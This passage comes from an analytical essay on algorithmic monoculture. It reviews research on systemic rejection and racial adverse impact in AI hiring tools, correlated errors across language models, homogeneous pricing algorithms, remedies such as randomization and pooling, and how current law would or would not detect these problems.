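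In their Stanford HAI summary, *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers take this contrast to suggest that market concentration matters. The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because Kline and his co-authors designed their résumés to be equally appealing so that they could isolate the effect of traits such as race. That removed the differences in quality that might lead separate employers to reject the same real person. With equally good applicants, we would expect little overlap in rejections even if every company were excellent at spotting talent.

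The experiment shows that these companies had no strong shared dislike of particular fictitious applicants. To show that a single vendor increases overlap in rejections, researchers would need to follow the same real applicants through companies with different vendors and see who got interviews and jobs. Creel told Smith that the study was the first to show in real hiring data that relying on one vendor could keep some applicants from getting any interviews. The data show only who got no recommendations, though applicants without one probably rarely get an interview.

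### Racial disparities that disappear in the average

The study's finding about race doesn't depend on knowing who the best applicants were. Under US employment guidance, a position shows adverse impact if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, by a statistically significant margin. Adverse impact can be enough to start an investigation, but it doesn't prove that an employer broke the law.

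Of the positions with enough data to test, 82 (10.6%) showed adverse impact against Black applicants. These positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants. Stanford University's report and the Stanford HAI summary both describe the 25.9% as a share of Black applicants, but 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one such position. For Asian applicants, the figures are 5.3% of positions and 14.7% of applications. If both groups had been recommended for these positions at the top group's rate, about 40,800 more applications would have advanced.

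Pymetrics had found no such problem when it pooled the results for all its clients. The models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants overall, a ratio of about 0.90, which is above four-fifths. Stanford HAI's summary illustrates how this can happen by describing an imaginary tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs, so the two patterns cancel out.

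Dilution may matter more than cancellation here, since only four positions showed adverse impact against white applicants. Suppose ten positions each get the same number of applicants from two groups. At nine positions, the recommendation rate is 60% for both groups, while at the tenth it is 60% for the first group and 30% for the second. The second group's pooled rate is 57%, which is 0.95 times the first group's rate, even though the ratio at the tenth position is 0.5.

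Nobody knows what causes the disparities. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told Smith she guesses that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race, but stressed that the paper has no causal evidence. The disparities alone also don't show that monoculture is to blame. Kline and his co-authors found discrimination against distinctively Black names at 7% of positions in their experiment, where no single vendor did the screening.

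### Language models and the choice of baseline

Pymetrics's models are fairly simple, and employers can now use large language models to assess résumés instead. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether different language models make the same mistakes. They compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. If they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers, they would have agreed 33% and 13% of the time.

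Models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, agreed more. But so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. If that trend has continued, switching to a rival vendor's model may give an applicant less of a fresh chance than it seems to, especially if both models are good. (The newest models in the study date from 2024.)

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed data from the same two leaderboards and showed how much depends on the baseline. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and two unrelated models may both fall for them. So they used a standard model from educational testing, in which the chance that model $j$ gets item $i$ right is

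$$\Pr(\text{correct}) = \Phi(a_i\theta_j + d_i)$$

where $\theta_j$ is the model's ability, $d_i$ is how easy the item is, $a_i$ is how well the item separates strong models from weak ones, and $\Phi$ turns the result into a probability. Only agreement beyond what this formula predicts counts as excess. Once they allowed for difficulty, most of the excess agreement shrank, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

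That doesn't prove the models are independent, because the difficulty scores come from the models' own answers. If every model has the same blind spot, the items it affects look hard. Jo and colleagues showed this with 40 models of one type, random forests, trained to predict people's incomes. Analysed alone, these models showed almost no excess agreement, but the excess appeared when other types of model were included. Jo and colleagues also proved that a flexible enough baseline can account for any amount of agreement. They conclude that there is some real monoculture on the second leaderboard, where models cluster by developer and model family, and that the evidence from the first is inconclusive.

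Jo and colleagues did not test the hiring data, but the same problem arises there, with applicant quality in place of difficulty. An independence baseline treats all applicants as equally likely to be rejected by a given position, so it counts justified agreement as excess. Estimating quality from Pymetrics's own scores would have the opposite fault, since a good applicant whom all the models misjudged would look like a weak one. Toups and colleagues had defended the independence baseline by arguing that difficulty depends on who is judging. That is a good reason not to trust any single correction for difficulty, but it doesn't make the independence baseline neutral. The solution is a measure of quality from outside the system, such as the later job performance of people whom employers hired despite low scores.

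Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring, with 20 language models rating 60 real résumés against 30 job descriptions. In one test, each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews, compared with 75% if all the firms shared one model. When the firms used a varied mix of language models, about 20% got none, and some of those applicants may have been poor fits for the job.

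In a second test, each of 30 firms had one job to fill from the 60 applicants, so at least 30 people went without a job under any system. As Peng and Garg's theory predicts, applicants who were hired got jobs they liked better when all the firms shared a model. Sending 30 applications instead of one roughly doubled a person's chance of a job under a shared model, but multiplied it by about seven when firms ranked people at random. Among the arrangements that used language models, firms hired worst when they all shared one randomly chosen model and best when they used the newest models from several developers, because those models' greater accuracy outweighed the greater overlap in their mistakes.

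## Market concentration, and what regulators and deployers can do

Firms in Kim and colleagues' simulation hired best when they used models from several developers. This might suggest that regulators should stop any one vendor from growing too large, which Creel and Hellman call the conceptually simplest solution. They favour making it illegal for one company, or one company's algorithms, to dominate hiring or lending across a sector, but they doubt that this would be enough because rival companies often train on the same data.

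Their example is ImageNet, a public collection of 14 million labelled photographs on which many teams have trained competing image classifiers. These classifiers share mistakes that come from the collection. For instance, they rely heavily on background textures, so they mistake a squirrel on a wet stone for a sea lion. Medicine has a similar problem. *Algorithmic Pluralism* notes that healthcare algorithms draw disproportionately on data from a few large hospitals in California, Massachusetts and New York.

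A single vendor, however, can sell quite different models. Pymetrics had hundreds, and no applicant in the simulation failed them all. If the results of one vendor's models were independent, those models would shut out far fewer people than equally strict models that came from rival vendors but always gave the same results. A regulator judging by market share would still worry more about the single vendor. Bommasani and colleagues conclude in their 2026 hiring study that existing measures of market concentration, while valuable, will not accurately measure systemic rejection.

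Concentration makes some other harms more likely. Bommasani and colleagues note that by May 2023 a single vendor, HireVue, was supplying more than 60 of the Fortune 100 companies and eight of the ten biggest federal agencies. A long outage at HireVue could delay hiring at thousands of employers, whether or not its models reach the same decisions about the same applicants.

### Foundation model providers

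Five résumé screeners from five vendors might all run on one company's foundation model, which a count of vendors would not show. *Algorithmic Pluralism* warns that foundation models can make standardised errors more likely in this way.

The evidence so far doesn't show that having fewer providers always leads to more shared rejections. In the 2022 experiments, models built on CLIP overlapped less in their failures than models trained from scratch, and Kim and colleagues found that accurate language models share mistakes even when they come from different companies. Capping any provider's market share might therefore do little for an applicant whom all the leading models misjudge. To find out, a regulator would have to run the finished screening tools on the same applicants and compare who passes.

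The number of providers matters more directly for the risks that concern OSFI and the FSB. If a bank's AI supplier fails, a second supplier is useful even if its model gives the same answers.

### When similar algorithms weaken competition

Regulators usually worry about concentration because it can raise prices. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* shows how similar algorithms could raise prices even if the firms remain separate and never communicate.

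In the paper's model, two firms sell the same product, and each decides whether to offer a customer the full price or a discount. Some customers are willing to pay the full price, and the rest will buy only at the discount. Each firm uses an algorithm to predict which kind of customer it has. If the firms offer different prices, a customer willing to pay the full price usually takes the cheaper offer, but sometimes doesn't compare them.

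The table shows an example that follows the model's rules. A sale earns a profit of 3 at full price and 1 at the discount, 75% of customers would pay the full price, and each algorithm guesses right 80% of the time. When the prices differ, 10% of the customers willing to pay the full price pay it.

| | Independent algorithms | One shared algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Customers willing to pay full price who do pay it | 67% | 80% |
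| Discount-only customers to whom neither firm offers the discount | 4% | 20% |
| Firms' combined profit per customer | 2.00 | 2.15 |

If one firm wrongly withholds a discount, a consumer may still get it from a rival, unless the rival uses the same algorithm and makes the same mistake. The paper proves that, as long as both firms follow their algorithms, consumers are always worse off as the algorithms' errors become more correlated.

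The firms don't always gain. A firm that charges the full price wants its rival to do the same, so that the rival can't undercut it. But a firm that offers the discount would rather its rival charged more. Which of these matters more depends on how readily customers compare prices. Let σ be the chance that a customer willing to pay the full price does so when a cheaper offer exists, θ the share of such customers, and R the ratio of full-price profit to discount profit. Firms gain from correlation when

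$$\sigma < \frac{R\theta - 1}{2\theta(R-1)}$$

In the example the threshold is about 0.42 and σ is 0.1, so the firms gain. They would even give up some accuracy. With the same prices and customers, they earn slightly more from a shared algorithm that is right 60% of the time than from independent ones that are right 71% of the time. (The paper gives 72%, which by its own formulas is slightly too high.)

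Creel and her co-authors also simulated two firms that used census data to predict whether a person earns over $50,000. Each firm could choose a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, or a more accurate random forest. Even with separate training data, two logistic regressions agreed more than two random forests did. When customers were price-sensitive and full-price sales were much more profitable than discounted ones, each firm earned more if both chose the less accurate method. The researchers picked the models' settings to create this trade-off, so the experiment doesn't show how common the trade-off is.

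Two firms wouldn't necessarily switch to a less accurate model on their own. If both already use the more accurate independent models, the first to switch loses money unless its rival follows. Creel and her co-authors think this matters for antitrust law. US law forbids agreements to fix prices, but it usually allows firms to respond to the market in parallel. Courts therefore look for "plus factors", such as conduct that goes against a firm's own interests. Publicly adopting a worse model could be one, since it might invite a competitor to do the same. Choosing the best available model would not normally count, even if every competitor chose it too.

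The model assumes two fixed prices and firms that know how accurate and how correlated their algorithms are, and nobody has tested it on a real market. But it describes a case where Hedden and Raghavan's main reply to Creel doesn't apply, because the number of sales isn't fixed. When both firms wrongly refuse someone a discount, nobody else gets it instead.

### Drawing models at random

If counting vendors is the wrong test, regulators need another. *Algorithmic Pluralism* takes one from the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin, who studies "bottlenecks", the narrow places people must get through to reach opportunities. A bottleneck is severe if it affects many people and opportunities and is hard to get around. Fishkin discusses an imaginary society where being a warrior is the only good life and everyone takes the same test at sixteen to become one. Even if every child had the same training, those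 with other talents would have no other way to reach a good life.

The paper considers five things that could be plural: the components of algorithms, the criteria they use, the decision processes around them, the organisations that decide, and the opportunities open to different kinds of people. It argues that only the last is necessary, and that the others are valuable when they help bring it about. In one example, a single algorithm gives 99% of people a good life and excludes a different 1% each year, so the society has plural opportunity without polyculture. Ten different algorithms that always chose the same people would not provide plural opportunity.

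Creel and Hellman's preferred remedy is to keep the shared system but make it partly random. In their example, 1,000 people apply, ten of them are qualified, and two classifiers each find nine of the ten. One misses Juan and the other misses Alice, so each is 99.9% accurate (the paper misprints this as 99.99%). If five firms all use the classifier that misses Juan, all five reject him. If each firm instead picks one of the two at random, the probability that all five reject him is $0.5^5$, or about 3%. Alice, who faced no such risk before, now has the same probability of being rejected by all five.

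Each firm's classifier must be drawn separately. If the vendor tosses one coin and gives every firm the same classifier, either Juan or Alice still fails everywhere. A vendor can avoid this by choosing a classifier at random for each application, even if it supplies the whole market.

*Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024), which Creel wrote with Jain and Wilson, makes a broader case for lotteries. It relies on Broome's view of claims and chances, which supports a lottery weighted by the strength of each person's claim. The paper also argues, on practical grounds, that decision-makers who always choose the same candidates never learn how the others would have done.

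### How different are equally good models?

Juan's chances improve because one of the two classifiers recognises that he is qualified. In *Allocation Multiplicity*, Jain, Wang, Creel and colleagues (2025) tested how often this happens. They simulated choosing patients for a care programme, using a partly synthetic version of a hospital's records. A patient qualified if they would have at least a certain number of chronic illnesses the following year. The researchers used four methods, such as changing the training data or the features, to build many models of nearly equal accuracy. For each model, they gave the available places to the patients it scored highest.

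When 32% of patients qualified but there were places for only 25%, between 10% and 30% of the qualified patients, depending on the method, got no place from any of the models. Choosing a model at random would not help those patients. They were left out partly because the models shared a bias, with all of them giving Black patients systematically lower scores than other equally sick patients.

The researchers also compared the models' choices with every possible selection with the same number of qualified patients. Two models treated a given patient the same way about 95% of the time, compared with about 75% for two of these possible selections picked at random. This comparison makes the models look worse than they are, because nobody could pick from the full set without already knowing who was qualified.

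A lottery near the cutoff did somewhat better. If there are 100 places, the 75 patients with the highest scores get in automatically, and a weighted lottery among the next 50 fills the other 25. Jain and colleagues put the loss at around 1% of utility, meaning the share of places that go to qualified patients, with a range from almost nothing to about two percentage points across the four settings they report. They write that the lottery beat every other method on every fairness measure, but in their own results, models built on different features spread the places more widely when 55% of patients qualified and there were places for 25%.

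The lottery also does nothing for anyone ranked below 125th. It helps people with borderline scores, but Creel's "algorithmic Job" may be someone whose score is wrongly far below the cutoff. Helping that person requires better data, a different kind of assessment, or giving everyone a small chance of being selected.

### Pooling what firms know

Creel and Hellman's ensemble draws one model at random for each decision, so different firms can get different answers. Hedden and Raghavan instead suggest averaging all the firms' scores into a single ranking that every firm uses, which would still be monoculture, but with much better information.

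They simulated 1,000 candidates whose true values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate of a candidate's value has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. Under ordinary monoculture, all firms use the same estimate, while under polyculture each firm uses its own. The pooled system averages all the firms' estimates, so with 25 firms the typical error falls from 0.5 to 0.1. Firms hired the best candidates under the pooled system, with polyculture a close second and ordinary monoculture further behind, whether they hired in turn or all at once.

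Pooling has less of an advantage over ordinary monoculture if the firms' errors are correlated, and Hedden and Raghavan think real errors are. They also doubt that pooling is practical, because reproducing the judgement of many hiring managers would require asking them all about each candidate, which might defeat the purpose of having an algorithm.

Pooling data could also raise competition problems. Bommasani and colleagues warn that rival employers who pool data to train a vendor's algorithms may compete less for workers. The pricing model doesn't prove this, since it is only about prices, and the incentives in hiring may be quite different. In that model, a firm may gain by making the same mistakes as its rival, but an employer can gain by spotting a good candidate whom its rivals overlook. Hedden and Raghavan expect this incentive to limit how bad a shared hiring algorithm can get.

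Pooling also doesn't fully answer Creel's complaint. It should misjudge fewer good candidates, but anyone it does misjudge gets the same low score everywhere.

### Trying people who look unpromising

Hedden and Raghavan think the best objection to monoculture may be that it discourages exploration, an objection its critics have barely developed. If the first few recruiters ignore a good candidate's profile, a platform may stop showing it, and nobody will discover the mistake. With several separate systems, one of them may still show the candidate to recruiters.

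They modelled this as a choice between two options of unknown quality, where each person picks whichever has done better so far. If an option does badly at first by chance, people may never try it again. They proved that, over a long enough period, a population that shares all its information is more likely than one split into separate groups to misidentify the better option.

Hiring forces some exploration, because firms can't all hire the same person. Even so, polyculture did better than ordinary monoculture in a simulation with 100 candidates and 200 rounds of hiring. The pooled system led to better hires than either, and it revealed the best candidates about as well as polyculture did. In the simulation, every firm learns how well every other firm's employees perform, which Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge is unrealistic.

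They add that Google, Netflix and LinkedIn already experiment with lower-ranked options, and suggest that randomization might give a monoculture some of the benefits of polyculture. So they see some promise in Creel's remedy, although they reject her argument about exclusion.

### What current law would detect

Bommasani and colleagues discuss three areas of law that apply to hiring algorithms. None of them seems likely to detect systemic rejection.

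New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 directly regulates hiring algorithms through independent bias audits. Research has found that employers' discretion over whether the law covers them limits its effect. A vendor can give the auditor data from many employers, and the city's worked example appears to combine all of that data, which could hide disparities at particular positions. Because the audits compare groups, they wouldn't show that one person had been rejected by ten companies. The vendor's combined data could show this if the records identified which applications came from the same person.

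The EU AI Act treats systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk by default, a category separate from "systemic risk". Bommasani and colleagues expected the duties on providers and deployers of these systems to begin in August 2026, but they wrote before the EU amended the Act in July, so that date may have changed. A vendor could look for systemic rejection among its own models as part of its risk management, but it would need a rival's data to detect overlap with the rival's models.

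In the United States, the four-fifths rule is based on Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. A 2025 executive order put the underlying theory of disparate impact under scrutiny, and in mid-2026 Bommasani and colleagues thought it unclear how this would affect policy. The rule compares protected groups at one position, so even if it survives intact, it would not help a person whom many employers reject for reasons unrelated to race, sex or another protected characteristic.

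### Recommendations from the hiring study

Bommasani and colleagues make four recommendations, mostly with the United States in mind:

- **Audit each position.** Regulators and auditors should measure adverse impact position by position, since combined figures can hide it.
- **Watch the market.** Agencies should look for systemic rejection. The annual workforce reports that large US employers file can't show it, because they contain only anonymous totals. Agencies could use their investigative powers to get vendors' data, or track unemployment and the length of job searches if privacy rules prevent them from linking applications.
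- **Monitor monoculture itself.** Agencies should find out how common it is and consider how much dependence on shared systems is acceptable, including the risks from outages and weaker competition.
- **Consider mandatory access for researchers.** The EU's Digital Services Act already requires very large online platforms to give researchers access. The authors worry that their own findings may discourage other vendors from sharing data voluntarily.

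These proposals are much more cautious than Creel and Hellman's proposal to outlaw dominance by one company. They would mainly help show how big the problem is, which seems sensible given that it was impossible to tell from the study whether the rejected applicants were any good.

Vendors and employers could act without waiting for new laws. Bommasani told Smith that vendors should measure adverse impact for each of their models, and that employers should ask for the results before they buy. Sarah Bana advised employers to let a random subset of applicants through the first screen, see how they fare, and repeat this regularly as jobs change.

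Bana's suggestion would add little work for recruiters. The average Pymetrics position received 2,404 applications, and the average rejection rate implies that the model rejected about 1,000 of them. Letting through a random 2% of those would give recruiters 20 more people to consider. Over time, the employer would learn how many good candidates its model was missing, giving it the outside measure of quality that the research lacks. If ten employers each did this, a person rejected by all ten models would still have about an 18% chance of having at least one recruiter look at their application.
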